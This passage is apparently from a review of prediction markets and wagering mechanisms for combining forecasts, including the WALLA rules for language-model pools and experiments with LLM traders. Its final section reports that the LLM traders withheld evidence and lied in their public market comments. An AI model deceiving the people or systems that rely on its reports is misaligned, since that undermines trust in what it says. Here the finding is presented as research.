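Because the price appears on both sides of the equation, a program has to find it by repeated adjustment, which took 5 to 15 steps in the experiments. As η grows, the result approaches a logarithmic pool weighted by budget. A logarithmic pool gives more weight than a linear pool does to outcomes that several traders consider plausible.

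When traders bet on one question at a time, their budgets change by Bayes' rule, applied to their adjusted beliefs. This makes sense if one trader is right and the task is to find out which. Storkey and colleagues point out that the best forecast is often a combination, and give a different procedure for that case. Each trader divides its budget equally among many past questions and bets on all of them at once, and its total return becomes its new budget. Repeating this is the same as a standard method for fitting mixture weights. In the alternating example, it would leave the two models with equal budgets and the price at 0.6. The operator needs a stock of resolved questions and needs to know what the models would have answered before those questions resolved.

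### Early experiments with classifiers

*An Introduction to Artificial Prediction Markets for Classification* (Barbu and Lay, 2011) directly specifies how traders bet, without deriving it from a utility function. Each trader has a betting function, which gives the fraction of its budget to bet on each answer at each price. The price is the one at which the total amount of money stays the same whichever answer is right.

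The simplest betting function is constant, meaning the trader bets in proportion to its beliefs whatever the price. The price is then the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by budget. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees grown from random samples of the training data. It is the special case in which the traders are trees with equal budgets that never change. Hu (2012), in *Combinatorial Modelling and Learning with Prediction Markets*, prefers Storkey's approach to betting functions because it derives bets from traders' preferences, but the two approaches give the same market when the betting functions are constant. A trader that bets its whole budget in proportion to its beliefs is a Kelly bettor, and one that bets a fixed fraction of its budget this way is a fractional Kelly bettor.

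Training the market means running it on examples with known answers and letting the budgets change. Barbu and Lay prove that, with constant betting and suitably scaled bets, this adjusts the budgets to maximize the probability that the market gives to the right answers in the training data. They tested the method on 31 public datasets, using 50 trees for each, and compared it with a random forest made of the same trees. Each leaf of a tree was a trader that bet only on the cases that reached it.

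The market with constant betting had a significantly lower error rate than the forest on 22 of the 31 datasets. Two versions in which traders bet less as the price rose were significantly better than the forest on 19 and 22 datasets. None of the three was significantly worse on any dataset. The gains were mostly small. The error rate fell from 16.6% to 14.1% on a sonar dataset and from 2.8% to 2.0% on one about cars, but only from 43.2% to 43.1% on one about poker hands. In a separate test on 54 CT scans, a market built from the components of an existing classifier detected 81.2% of lymph nodes at three false alarms per scan, compared with 79.6% for the original classifier.

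Constant betting did as well as the versions that responded to price, so most of the benefit seems to have come from fitting the weights, which an operator could have done without a market.

Storkey and colleagues found that the pooling rule can matter more than the budgets. On seven datasets, they compared a random forest of 20 trees with a market of the same trees in which the traders had different values of η, all above 1. The market gave higher probabilities to the right answers on all seven. It also did better than a market with logarithmic utility. On the largest dataset, for letter recognition, switching to isoelastic utility helped more than adjusting the budgets. Adjusting budgets was more useful when some traders predicted poorly. The traders in these experiments were small classifiers with plenty of labelled examples. An operator with a group of language models answering a few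 dozen questions has much less to learn from.

### Logical induction

The Kelly guarantee compares the market only with the traders in it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) extends the idea to a theoretical market that includes every betting strategy that a program can carry out efficiently. Traders bet on mathematical statements, such as "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7". A computer can settle this one, but a reasoner needs a probability until it does.

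Standard probability theory doesn't allow for this kind of uncertainty. One classic argument for the theory is that a rational person's probabilities should not let anyone make a set of bets with that person that is sure to win. But *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains that a bookmaker who knows a single theorem the person doesn't can always make such bets. Nobody with limited time to think can meet the requirement, so the paper replaces it with a weaker one.

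A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true. Each day, the reasoner posts prices at which anyone may buy or sell, while a slow theorem prover adds to a list of proved statements. A trader is a program that reads the prices each day and places orders. It is efficient if the time it takes to choose its strategy for day n grows no faster than some power of n. Each day, its holdings have one value for every assignment of true or false to the statements that doesn't contradict those proved so far. The trader exploits the market if, over time, these values never fall below some fixed floor but rise without limit. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trader can exploit the market.

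For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever. A trader that buys one share a day can lose only what it spends before the proof appears. From then on it gains 50 cents a day, so it exploits the market. Traders can also profit from statements that are never settled. If "A or B" is provable but neither A nor B is, a trader that keeps buying A at 20 cents and B at 30 cents gains at least 50 cents on every pair.

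Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can compute such prices. Their construction has the following steps:

1. List all efficient traders, and let only the first n take part on day n.
2. For each trader and each whole number of dollars d, make a version that reduces its orders so that it can never lose more than d.
3. Add up all the versions, giving a weight of 2^(−k−d) to the version of trader k with budget d. The combined trader can never lose more than $2 in total.
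4. Each day, find prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true.

The last step is to find prices at which the combined trader can't make a profit. The procedure takes a list of prices, adds to each the number of shares the combined trader would buy at those prices (or subtracts the number it would sell), and limits the result to between 0 and 1. If orders change continuously with prices, this procedure leaves at least one list of prices unchanged, by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. At those prices, the combined trader buys a share only if it costs $1 and sells one only if the price is zero, so it can't make a profit. A program can search for prices close enough to these that the possible gain on day n is at most 2^(−n) dollars, or at most $1 over all days. If any single trader could exploit the market, the combined trader would too, because it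 includes a fixed fraction of that trader's bets and its losses from other bets are limited.

The amount a trader buys or sells must change continuously with the price. Consider a statement that is true only if its own price is below 50 cents. If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, they would want to trade at every price.

This one requirement has many consequences, including a form of calibration. Suppose that a program can quickly write out a series of statements, all of which can eventually be settled, and that infinitely many of them are priced close to 80%. If the fraction of those priced close to 80% that are true approaches a limit, that limit is about 80%. Otherwise a trader could profit. If 90% were true, for example, it could buy shares at 80 cents and gain 10 cents per share on average.

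The condition about settling down is needed because errors can be correlated. Garrabrant and colleagues describe statements in blocks of 1, 10, 100 and so on, where a digit of π that is too hard to compute determines whether a whole block is true or false. The right price is 50% each time, but the observed frequency swings back and forth forever because each new block is larger than all the previous ones combined. They also prove a stronger result for cases with good feedback, where a fast program can settle each statement before the next one needs a price. The average difference between price and truth then goes to zero, both across all the statements and across any infinite subset that an efficient rule selects using the prices. This is more useful than calibration alone, which a reasoner can fake by misreporting.

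Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It finds prices by brute-force search and simulates an ever-growing list of traders, most of them useless. Its guarantees concern only the long run, so one could replace the prices on the first million days with arbitrary numbers and the result would still be a logical inductor.

No program can work out in advance how long the prices will take to become accurate. Suppose a program could set deadlines by which the price of any provable statement must come within 10 cents of $1, within 1 cent, and so on. The price of an unprovable statement eventually stays below $1 by at least some fixed amount, so it would miss one of the deadlines. Someone could then use the program to decide which statements are provable, and logicians have shown that no program can do that.

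## One-round wagers as aggregation weights

A budget built up over many questions reflects a model's past record, but not an advantage it has only on the current question, such as access to a relevant document. A wagering mechanism lets each model account for such an advantage when it chooses its stake. Each model submits a forecast and a stake once, without seeing the other submissions. The operator can use the stakes as weights in a linear or logarithmic pool, and redistributes money when the question resolves. Because the models don't trade in sequence, the order in which they submit can't affect the result.

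### The weighted-score rule

Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2008), in *Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting*, proposed the standard version. Each model gets a score between 0 and 1 under a proper scoring rule, here one minus the Brier penalty. If model i scores sᵢ and stakes wᵢ, and all the stakes add up to W, its net payment is

wᵢ × (sᵢ − Σⱼ wⱼsⱼ / W).

A model gains if it scores better than the stake-weighted average and loses if it scores worse. The table applies this rule to three models whose reports match their actual estimates.

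| Forecast | Stake | Payment if yes | Payment if no | Payment the model expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | $100 | −$9.25 | +$25.75 | +$4.75 |
| 0.7 | $100 | −$2.25 | +$12.75 | +$2.25 |
| 0.9 | $200 | +$11.50 | −$38.50 | +$6.50 |

The stake-weighted linear pool is 0.775. At most $38.50 of the $400 changes hands, because models lose their whole stake only in extreme cases.

Designers of such rules look for several properties:

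- Incentive compatibility: a model expects the highest payment if it reports what it believes.
- Budget balance: the payments add up to zero, so the operator needs no subsidy.
- Voluntary participation: an honest model doesn't expect to lose money by taking part.
- Normality: if another model's forecast moves to what a given model believes, that model expects to earn less.
- No arbitrage: no report makes money whatever the answer.
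- Sybilproofness: an owner gains nothing by splitting a stake among several accounts.

The weighted-score rule has all of these except no arbitrage. To see why it rewards honesty, one can collect the two places where a model's own score appears. The payment becomes

wᵢ(W − wᵢ)/W × (sᵢ − the others' stake-weighted average score).

The model's forecast affects only sᵢ, and the scoring rule is proper, so the model does best by reporting honestly. *An Axiomatic Characterization of Wagering Mechanisms* (Lambert, Langford and colleagues, 2014) proves that the Brier version is essentially the only smooth rule that treats all participants alike, is sybilproof, doesn't depend on the currency, and always pays more for forecasts closer to the truth.

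The table shows that this property is missing. Each of the three models has a positive expected gain according to its own forecast, even though the payments add up to zero. *Removing Arbitrage from Wagering Mechanisms*, by Chen, Devanur and colleagues, shows that a participant can collect some of this money without risk. If the model at 0.7 reported 0.8, the stake-weighted average of the other two forecasts, it would gain $1.50 whatever the answer. Reporting 0.7 honestly still has a higher expected gain, $2.25. A model can't work out which report is risk-free without seeing the other forecasts, but models that share their forecasts could.

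Chen and colleagues remove the sure gain by comparing a model's score with the score of the others' average forecast, instead of with the average of the others' scores. The average forecast scores at least as well as the individual forecasts do on average, so models earn less and the operator keeps the difference, which is $2.42 in the example whichever answer is right. However, this change sacrifices normality. Suppose three models with equal stakes report 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7. The average of the outer two is 0.4, so the middle model earns nothing. If the model at 0.1 switches to 0.4, the middle model should regard this as stiffer competition, yet it now expects a profit because the average of the other two forecasts has moved to 0.55.

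Chen and colleagues prove that normality and no arbitrage conflict whenever payments change continuously with forecasts and no model loses money when all the models agree. Under normality, a model's expected payment is lowest when all the others share its belief. If that minimum is at least zero, an honest model's expected payment is positive whenever the others disagree among themselves, whatever it believes. At some belief, its payments for yes and no are equal, so it gains whatever the outcome, which violates no arbitrage.

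### Why the best stake is all or nothing

Let A be the amount by which a model expects its score to exceed the others' average. Its expected payment is A × wᵢ(W − wᵢ)/W, which rises with every extra dollar staked if A is positive. If A is negative, the best stake is zero. The model at 0.9 expects $6.50 from its $200 stake and would expect $8.67 from $400. Even a model with a tiny expected advantage would stake as much as the operator allows, so the stakes don't measure the size of the advantage, and the pool becomes a plain average of the models that take part.

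Even the choice to take part may carry little information. A model that keeps its belief whatever the others report never expects to score worse than they do, because its own forecast has the best expected score under that belief. If all the models do this, they all stake the maximum, and the pool is the unweighted average of their forecasts. A model stakes nothing only if it accepts that the others may know more.

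But a model can gain by misreporting if seeing the other reports would change its belief. The multiplier (W − wᵢ)/W depends on the total staked, which the model doesn't know when it reports. If the total tends to be larger when the answer is no, errors are penalized more in that case, and the model does best to lower its forecast a little. Lambert and colleagues give an example with three players and even odds. An uninformed player bets $1 for fun, and another knows the answer and bets the maximum of $10. A third bets $10 if it learns that the answer is no and otherwise stays out. The uninformed player believes the probability is 50% but does best to report 49%. This bias is small and shrinks as the number of participants grows, so all-or-nothing stakes are the more serious problem.

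The operator could set the stakes by formula. *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (2020) applies the weighted-score rule to a series of questions, with each participant staking a fixed fraction of its accumulated winnings. Participants still do best by reporting honestly on each question. This isn't true of the Kelly market in the previous section if traders care only about expected profit. Luo and colleagues show that the Kelly market is the same rule with a different score, the trader's probability for the right answer divided by the pool's. A small trader maximizing its expected profit under that score would claim certainty. The 2020 scheme's incentive for honesty comes with a weaker guarantee, since its bound on regret grows with the square root of the number of questions instead of staying constant. Both schemes base the weights only on past results.

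### Stakes proportional to advantage

Luo and colleagues propose a family of rules called WALLA, for "advantage-aligned wagering mechanisms for LLM aggregation". The payment is

wᵢ × (sᵢ − b − c wᵢ),

where b is a baseline calculated only from the other models' forecasts and stakes, and c is a positive number that the operator chooses. The last term is a charge that grows with the square of the stake.

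Honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning it is best whatever the other models do, because once a model has fixed its stake, its forecast affects only sᵢ, and the scoring rule is proper. The total staked no longer multiplies the payment, so the proof also covers models that would revise their beliefs after seeing the other reports. The proof holds for any positive stake, even a badly chosen one.

To find the best stake, let A now be the expected value of sᵢ − b. The expected payment is wA − cw², which is highest at w = A/(2c), or at zero if A is negative. The best stake is therefore proportional to the expected advantage when that advantage is positive. With c = 1/2, the value in the experiments below, a model that expects to beat the baseline by 0.2 stakes 0.2 and expects to earn 0.02. If it staked 0.4, the charge would cancel the expected gain. A model with an expected advantage of 0.1 stakes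 half as much and gets half the weight.

However, A is the advantage the model believes it has. Suppose a model knew the other forecasts and kept its own. If the baseline is the others' average score, its expected advantage would be the average squared distance between its forecast and theirs. For models at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, with the others' stakes equal in each case, the best stakes would be 0.050, 0.025 and 0.065. The model that disagreed most would get the most weight, whether or not it was right. Proportional stakes help only if models have learned when they outperform the others.

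Luo and colleagues offer two baselines. WALLA I uses the stake-weighted average of the others' scores, and WALLA II uses the score of the others' stake-weighted average forecast.

| Rule | Normality | No arbitrage | Operator's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted-score rule | Yes | No | Always zero |
| Chen and colleagues' rule | No | Yes | Never a loss |
| WALLA I | Yes | No | Limited loss |
| WALLA II | No | Yes | Limited loss |

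The sure gain in WALLA I is small. If two models report 0.6 and 0.9 with equal stakes, a third model that reports 0.75 beats the baseline by 0.0225 whatever the answer and earns a profit of 0.00025 with the best stake.

The payments no longer add up to zero, because a model's own score isn't part of its baseline. Luo and colleagues prove that, with scores between 0 and 1, the operator can't lose more than 1/(4c) on a question, however many models take part. With c = 1/2, the limit is 0.5, and the operator makes a profit whenever the stakes total more than 2. Raising c lowers the limit but shrinks every best stake and expected payment in the same proportion, leaving the weights unchanged.

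The charge also removes sybilproofness, because two small stakes incur a smaller total charge than one large stake. Suppose the others' stakes total 1 and a model's expected score is 0.2 higher than theirs. Under WALLA I, its expected profit is 0.020 with one account and 0.030 with two accounts that stake 0.15 each. Using two accounts also raises its weight in the pool from 17% to 23%.

### How models learn to stake

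A model can't calculate its expected advantage directly because it has no access to the other models' information, so WALLA trains a small neural network for each model to set its stake, using past payments. After the model has read the question and any accompanying document, the network takes the model's last hidden state, the list of numbers from which the model computes its answer, and outputs a stake. When the question resolves, the model can calculate sᵢ − b from its own payment and stake, without seeing the other models' forecasts. The best stake in hindsight is (sᵢ − b)/(2c), or zero if that is negative, and training moves the network's output toward this target. All the networks train at the same time, while the language models themselves stay unchanged.

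This target makes models stake too much. Suppose that, on some type of question, a model beats the baseline by 0.3 half the time and falls short by 0.3 the other half. Its expected advantage and best stake are both zero. But with c = 1/2, the hindsight stakes are 0.3 and 0, and the network learns their average, 0.15. Luo and colleagues note that their training method pushes stakes toward zero only weakly, which keeps models participating.

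Overstaking probably explains why models often lost money in the experiments. In a test with four models, all four lost money on average on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, though two of the losses were within the margin of error. Two lost money on MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams. Any of them could have avoided a loss by staking nothing, and an independent service might do so.

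### One informed copy among many

Luo and colleagues ran their experiments with four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 are general-purpose models, while Aloe and BioMistral specialize in medicine. Because the forecasts came directly from the models' output probabilities, with no attempts to misreport, the experiments test the weights but not the guarantee of honesty.

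The clearest test used PubMedQA, a set of yes-or-no questions answered by the abstracts of biomedical papers. The pool was 4, 8 or 12 copies of Aloe. For each question, one copy chosen at random saw the relevant abstract, and the others saw only the question. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the chance that a method gives a higher probability of yes to a randomly chosen question whose answer is yes than to one whose answer is no.

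| Method | AUC, 4 copies | AUC, 12 copies | ECE, 4 copies | ECE, 12 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 70.3% | 63.1% | 0.023 | 0.045 |
| WALLA I | 81.1% | 82.1% | 0.098 | 0.109 |
| WALLA II | 81.1% | 78.7% | 0.098 | 0.106 |
| Informed copy alone | 82.4% | 82.4% | 0.074 | 0.074 |

The plain average gets worse as the number of uninformed copies grows. WALLA I stays close to the informed copy, so the networks learned to detect when their model had received the abstract. But WALLA I is less well calibrated than the plain average. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is more than four times as large with 4 copies, and more than twice as large with 12. Part of this error comes from the informed copy, but WALLA I's ECE is larger than that copy's.

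WALLA is the better choice here for an operator that needs to tell likely answers from unlikely ones, but an operator that treats its probabilities as accurate would often be misled. On the Brier score, which reflects both discrimination and calibration, WALLA I beats the plain average by about 0.08 with either 4 or 12 copies.

A centralized method, stacked generalization (stacking), did better. It trains a single network on the hidden states of all the models and uses the network's output as the weights. With 4 copies, it had an AUC of 82.0% and an ECE of 0.075. With 12 copies, its Brier penalty was about 0.04 lower than that of WALLA I. An operator with access to every model's hidden states therefore has little reason to use wagers for this task.

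Wagers have a clearer advantage over stated confidence. Luo and colleagues built a synthetic dataset, BayesX, in which the evidence makes a well-informed model less confident. The prior probability is 0.1 or 0.9, and the evidence usually moves the correct probability toward 0.5. With 4 copies of Gemma 2, one of which saw the evidence, the plain average had a mean error of 0.33. Weighting by confidence raised the error to 0.44 because it favored the uninformed copies, while WALLA I had an error of only 0.09. With 12 copies, WALLA I's error rose to 0.24, compared with 0.08 for stacking. The informed copy still had the largest stake every time, but the error rose because the small stakes of the other eleven added up.

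### Four different models

In another test, the four models answered exam questions without any private documents, so a model's advantage came only from its own knowledge. The networks trained on MedMCQA and MMLU. For ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions, they used the stakes learned on MMLU. Each cell gives accuracy, then ECE.

| Method | MedMCQA | MMLU | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
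| Most accurate single model | 79.8%, 0.032 | 87.2%, 0.087 | 90.4%, 0.076 |
| Plain average | 76.5%, 0.081 | 85.2%, 0.051 | 87.4%, 0.074 |
| Weighted by confidence | 74.4%, 0.046 | 86.6%, 0.014 | 89.2%, 0.027 |
| WALLA I, linear pool | 81.2%, 0.076 | 86.8%, 0.033 | 89.9%, 0.062 |
| WALLA I, logarithmic pool | 80.3%, 0.021 | 87.4%, 0.029 | 90.7%, 0.030 |
| WALLA I, models calibrated first | 82.5%, 0.106 | 87.7%, 0.082 | 89.6%, 0.086 |
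| Stacking | 82.7%, 0.022 | 87.1%, 0.020 | 90.4%, 0.022 |

WALLA I with a linear pool was more accurate than the plain average on all three benchmarks, and slightly better calibrated. It clearly beat the best single model only on MedMCQA. On the other two, Gemma 2 alone did about as well, but an operator would have had to know in advance that it was the best model. Weighting by confidence was better calibrated than the linear version of WALLA on every benchmark, but its accuracy was poor on MedMCQA, where Gemma 2 was right only 63% of the time and had an ECE of 0.25.

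Luo and colleagues conclude that the learned stakes matter more than the pooling rule. This is true of accuracy, but calibration depends heavily on the rule. With the same method of learning stakes, logarithmic pooling cut the ECE on MedMCQA from 0.076 to 0.021 and roughly halved it on ARC-Challenge. With only Llama 3.1 and Aloe, however, it lowered the ECE on MedMCQA but raised it on MMLU from 0.018 to 0.031.

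Calibrating the individual models before pooling worsened the ECE on all three benchmarks, although it improved accuracy on two. This fits the argument in the first section that an average of calibrated forecasts is underconfident. When the models are overconfident, their overconfidence partly cancels the underconfidence that averaging introduces, and calibrating them first removes only the overconfidence. An operator could instead recalibrate the pooled forecast. *Forecast combinations* lists several methods for this, such as the beta-transformed linear pool, which passes the average through an adjustable curve.

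The hardest test used PubMedQA again, with all four models. One randomly chosen model saw the relevant abstract and another saw an irrelevant one, so a network had to judge both its model's ability and the usefulness of the document. The AUC was 72.8% for the plain average, 78.0% for WALLA I and 80.3% for stacking. Calibrating the models first raised WALLA I's AUC to 85.9%, but stacking did not use calibrated models. WALLA I's ECE was 0.119 with or without calibrated models, slightly worse than the plain average's 0.113. The logarithmic pool reduced the ECE to 0.041 but also lowered the AUC to 75.0%.

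All these stakes came from networks that read hidden states, which customers of commercial models can't access. Luo and colleagues suggest that such models might learn to choose stakes from information in their prompts. *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025) provides some early evidence on this. Three models bet a fictional currency on whether six other models would correctly answer each of 100 math and logic questions. Bets of at least 40,000 coins were right about 99% of the time, and bets of under 1,000 coins about 74% of the time. The stakes carried information about confidence, but WALLA requires stakes that reflect an advantage over the other models, so even a very confident model should stake nothing on a question that every model can answer.

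## Whether trading pools private information

Stakes and budgets can give more weight to better-informed models, but weighting doesn't help when each model has a different part of the answer. Suppose a takeover needs approval from shareholders and from a regulator, and each has an independent 50% chance of approving. One model has evidence that the shareholders approved, and another has evidence that the regulator did. Each model's forecast for the takeover is 50%, so every weighted average of the two is also 50%, although their combined evidence makes the takeover certain. Extremizing the forecast away from the 25% base rate raises it only to 75% if the two pieces of evidence are treated as independent given the outcome.

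A market can do better if traders learn from the price. If the price starts at 0.25, the first model moves it to 0.5. A rejection by the shareholders would have sent the price to zero, so the second model can infer that they approved, and it moves the price to 1.

### From agreement to pooling

Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people start from the same prior and their current probabilities are common knowledge (each knows the other's, knows that the other knows this, and so on), those probabilities must be equal. In 1982, John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed that people can reach this agreement by taking turns announcing their probabilities and updating on what they hear. Ostrovsky (2012) points out in *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders* that honest trading under a market scoring rule follows the same procedure.

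Traders can agree without having pooled their evidence. Suppose the question is whether American and European regulators will make the same decision about a merger, and each is independently as likely to approve it as to reject it. One model has the American decision and the other has the European one. Each gives a probability of 0.5 whatever that decision was, so neither moves the price from 0.5 or reveals its information to the other, although the two decisions together would settle the question.

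Ostrovsky calls a question like this non-separable, meaning that for some prior and some price, no trader wants to trade, whatever it has learned, even though the price is wrong. A question with no such prior and price is separable. The takeover question is separable. At any price between 0 and 1, a trader that knew of a rejection would sell, so a stalemate would require a prior that rules out rejections. Under that prior, both traders would be certain of a yes and would buy.

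An equivalent test is whether each possible piece of evidence can be given a number so that the total is positive whenever the answer is yes and negative whenever it is no. For the takeover, +1 for an approval and −2 for a rejection works. For the merger, the total would have to be positive for two approvals and for two rejections, and negative for both mixed cases. This is impossible because the two matching cases together contain the same four numbers as the two mixed cases, so both pairs have the same sum. Ostrovsky shows that a question is separable if the answer is yes in only one combination of circumstances, or if it depends on whether a sum of the traders' signals passes a threshold.

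Ostrovsky's theorem covers any market scoring rule based on a strictly proper score, including the LMSR, with any starting price. If the question is separable, the price approaches the right answer in every equilibrium (a set of strategies in which no trader expects to gain by deviating alone). If the question isn't separable, there is a prior and an equilibrium in which the price does not approach that answer.

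The proof uses a hypothetical observer who has no private evidence but knows the traders' strategies and sees every trade. The observer's beliefs must eventually settle, because a rational person never expects to change their mind in a particular direction. If they settled while the answer was still in doubt, separability would mean that some trader's estimate differed from the price. That trader could correct the price for a profit that doesn't shrink over time, so the traders wouldn't be in equilibrium.

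The theorem makes the strong assumption that traders share a prior, know what kind of evidence each of the others has, know one another's strategies and update perfectly. They must also be risk-neutral, have ample funds and be able to keep taking turns indefinitely. The theorem doesn't specify how many turns they need.

Small changes can also make a non-separable question separable, or the reverse. If the European regulator has a 51% chance of approving the merger, the model that knows of an American approval moves the price to 0.51, and its partner can work out the answer. Ostrovsky notes that almost any change to the prior has this effect, provided that traders don't randomize. But a real trader would have to treat a one-cent price change as conclusive evidence. Galanis and Mikhalishchev (2024) report that small changes in traders' private information can make a separable question non-separable.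 Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2019) show that pooling can fail even on separable questions if traders have imprecise beliefs and dislike unknown odds. The operator's starting price can then affect the result, which they also observed in an experiment.

### When traders wait or bluff

A trader that can trade more than once may profit by hiding its evidence at first. *Informational Substitutes* (Chen and Waggoner, 2017) shows that this depends on whether the traders' signals are substitutes or complements. Signals are substitutes if each is worth less to someone who already has the other, and complements if each is worth more. If two models have read the same document, their signals are perfect substitutes. In the merger example the signals are perfect complements, because knowing one decision is worthless without knowing the other.

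Suppose model A trades, then model B, then A again, in an LMSR with b = 100. A trader gains nothing by hiding its information on its last turn, so the final price reflects both signals whatever A does first. The two models' total expected profit is therefore fixed, and A does best by using its first turn to leave B as little profit as possible. The table compares two cases. In the first, each model has the result of a separate test that is right 80% of the time, and the price starts at 0.5. The second is the takeover before either model has seen its evidence, with the price starting at 0.25.

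| Evidence | A's expected profit if it trades honestly at once | A's expected profit if it waits |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate tests (substitutes) | $19.3 | $12.6 |
| Two required approvals (complements) | $21.6 | $34.7 |

With the tests, whichever model trades first gets the larger share, so A reveals its result immediately. With the approvals, A does better by letting B trade first. Chen and Waggoner prove more generally that traders rush to reveal their signals in every equilibrium if the signals are substitutes in a sufficiently strong sense, and that they delay as long as they can if the signals are strong complements. They also show that an operator can't always turn complements into substitutes by choosing a different scoring rule.

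Two earlier results, which Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues combined in a 2010 paper, are consistent with this. According to Ostrovsky's summary, immediate honesty is an equilibrium under the LMSR if signals are independent given the answer, as the two tests are. It generally is not an equilibrium if the signals are simply independent of each other, as the two approvals are. With signals of this second kind, no equilibrium guarantees that all uncertainty will disappear after a finite number of trades.

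Bluffing can pay more than waiting if the other trader is naive. Suppose A knows that the shareholders have rejected the takeover, prices must stay between 0.01 and 0.99, and B assumes that every trade is honest. A buys yes shares until the price is 0.5, as if the shareholders had approved, and loses $40.50 on them. Half the time, B knows that the regulator approved and moves the price to 0.99. A then moves it down to 0.01 and gains $459.50. The bluff has an expected profit of $189, compared with $28 for honest trading. A more careful B would give A's trades less weight, but would then learn less from the honest ones.

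An operator can remove the incentive to wait or bluff by letting each model trade only once. A model with no outside interest in the price then does best by trading honestly, because it has no later trade to profit from. Later traders still have to work out what the earlier ones knew.

### An experiment with language models

Galanis tested whether language models can make these inferences. In each market, three traders bet on whether a company's profits would exceed a target. The answer depended on three yes-or-no facts about the company's sales in different countries, each with a 50% chance of being yes. The traders knew how these facts determined the answer and who had seen which ones. All four versions of the puzzle were separable.

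| Version | The answer is yes if | Each trader sees | Actual facts | Prices after three honest trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | At least two facts are yes | One fact | Yes, yes, yes | 0.75, 1, 1 |
| Medium | All three are yes | One fact | Yes, yes, no | 0.25, 0.5, 0 |
| Hard | All three are yes | One fact | Yes, yes, yes | 0.25, 0.5, 1 |
| Very hard | Exactly two are yes | The two facts that share no number with it | Yes, yes, yes | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |

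In the very hard version, trader 1 sees facts 2 and 3, trader 2 sees facts 1 and 3, and trader 3 sees facts 1 and 2. Traders must learn from a price that doesn't move:

1. Trader 1 sees two yeses and sets the price at 0.5. If it had seen two noes, it would have set the price at 0, so everyone learns that facts 2 and 3 are not both no.
2. Trader 2 also sees two yeses and leaves the price at 0.5. If fact 3 were no, fact 2 would have to be yes, and trader 2 would know the answer and move the price to 0 or 1. Everyone therefore learns that fact 3 is yes.
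3. Trader 3 already knows that facts 1 and 2 are yes. It concludes that all three are yes and moves the price to 0.

This is a version of a well-known logic puzzle in which people must work out the color of their own hats from what others say. The models described that puzzle fairly accurately when Galanis asked about it separately, but none appeared to recognize it in the market.

The first wave, in January 2026, ran 1,772 markets with eight models: Claude Haiku 3.5 and 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-5 mini, and the small open models gemma3:4b and qwen3:8b. They formed twelve teams, eight with copies of a single model and four with a mix of models. Each trader had £1,000 to spend in an LMSR with b = 100, and its prompt listed how various trades would change the price. Galanis also varied the number of rounds (3, 6 or 9, with one trade per round), the starting price (0.3,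 0.5 or 0.7), whether traders could post public comments, and whether the prompt told them to maximize profit in the current round or over all rounds.

The median market gave the right answer a probability of almost 1 in the easy and medium versions, 0.73 in the hard one and 0.5 in the very hard one. Some markets failed badly, which these medians don't show. In April 2026, Galanis ran another 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were then among the strongest public models. The table groups markets by final price and gives the share in each group, first for January and then for April.

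| Version | Within 0.1 of the right answer | Within 0.1 of 0.5 | Within 0.1 of the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 68.5%, 80.6% | 3.9%, 0% | 5.8%, 0% |
| Medium | 69.3%, 100% | 4.6%, 0% | 15.2%, 0% |
| Hard | 44.0%, 51.4% | 8.3%, 8.3% | 26.4%, 18.8% |
| Very hard | 18.7%, 16.7% | 37.6%, 66.0% | 30.3%, 10.4% |

In the very hard version, the stronger models replaced confident errors with prices near 0.5, but they found the right answer no more often. A price of 0.5 does less harm than a confident error, but it gives the operator no information about the answer. The results for the hard version are more worrying for practical use, because the question there is only whether three things are all true. Even so, nearly a fifth of the April markets ended with prices that put the wrong answer close to certainty, slightly more than the 16.0% for the four most capable January teams.

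Some of the January successes are doubtful because each version always used the same facts. The weakest teams moved the price toward about 0.75 in both the hard and the very hard versions, although the right price was 1 in the hard version and 0 in the very hard one. A tendency to buy yes shares would raise the price in both versions, which would look like skill only in the hard one.

More capable teams in the January wave had smaller errors on average. Capability made no detectable difference to the median market, so the improvement came from avoiding extreme mistakes. Individual traders earned more if they were more capable and less if their competitors were more capable. If everyone had traded honestly and drawn the right inferences, each trader would have gained £25 on average. Instead, they lost £46, and only those in the third position made money.

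### What didn't help

Public comments, extra rounds and instructions to plan ahead had no significant effect on accuracy. The starting price had no significant effect on average either, though in the very hard version the worst markets did worse when they started closer to the right answer. The experiment was large enough to detect an average effect of comments as small as about 7% of the standard deviation in log loss. It was less able to detect an effect of planning instructions, particularly in the hard version.

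Galanis treats these null results as consistent with Ostrovsky's theorem, which implies that none of these changes should matter because traders should find the right answer with or without them. But in the harder versions the traders didn't find it, so comments could have helped a lot. Any trader could have written down what it had seen, and truthful comments from all three would have settled the question.

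Competition gave traders a reason to keep their evidence to themselves. Their private explanations averaged 83.5 words, while their public comments averaged 40. A model that judged the comments found more withholding and lying in all three harder versions than in the easy one. In another 1,728 markets, telling traders about the first wave's results made them more secretive and didn't improve accuracy.

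The models were secretive, but they didn't time their disclosures as a strategic trader would. A trader loses nothing by revealing its evidence after its last trade, which in a nine-round market comes in round 7 for the first trader and round 8 for the second. Neither became significantly more open at that point. Markets could last three, six or nine rounds, and comments became more truthful in rounds 3, 6 and 9, even when the prompt said that there were nine rounds. The models may have been reacting to these familiar numbers, but the third trader also always traded in those rounds. Chen and Waggoner's predictions about delay therefore seem to describe these models poorly, but might fit models that plan better.

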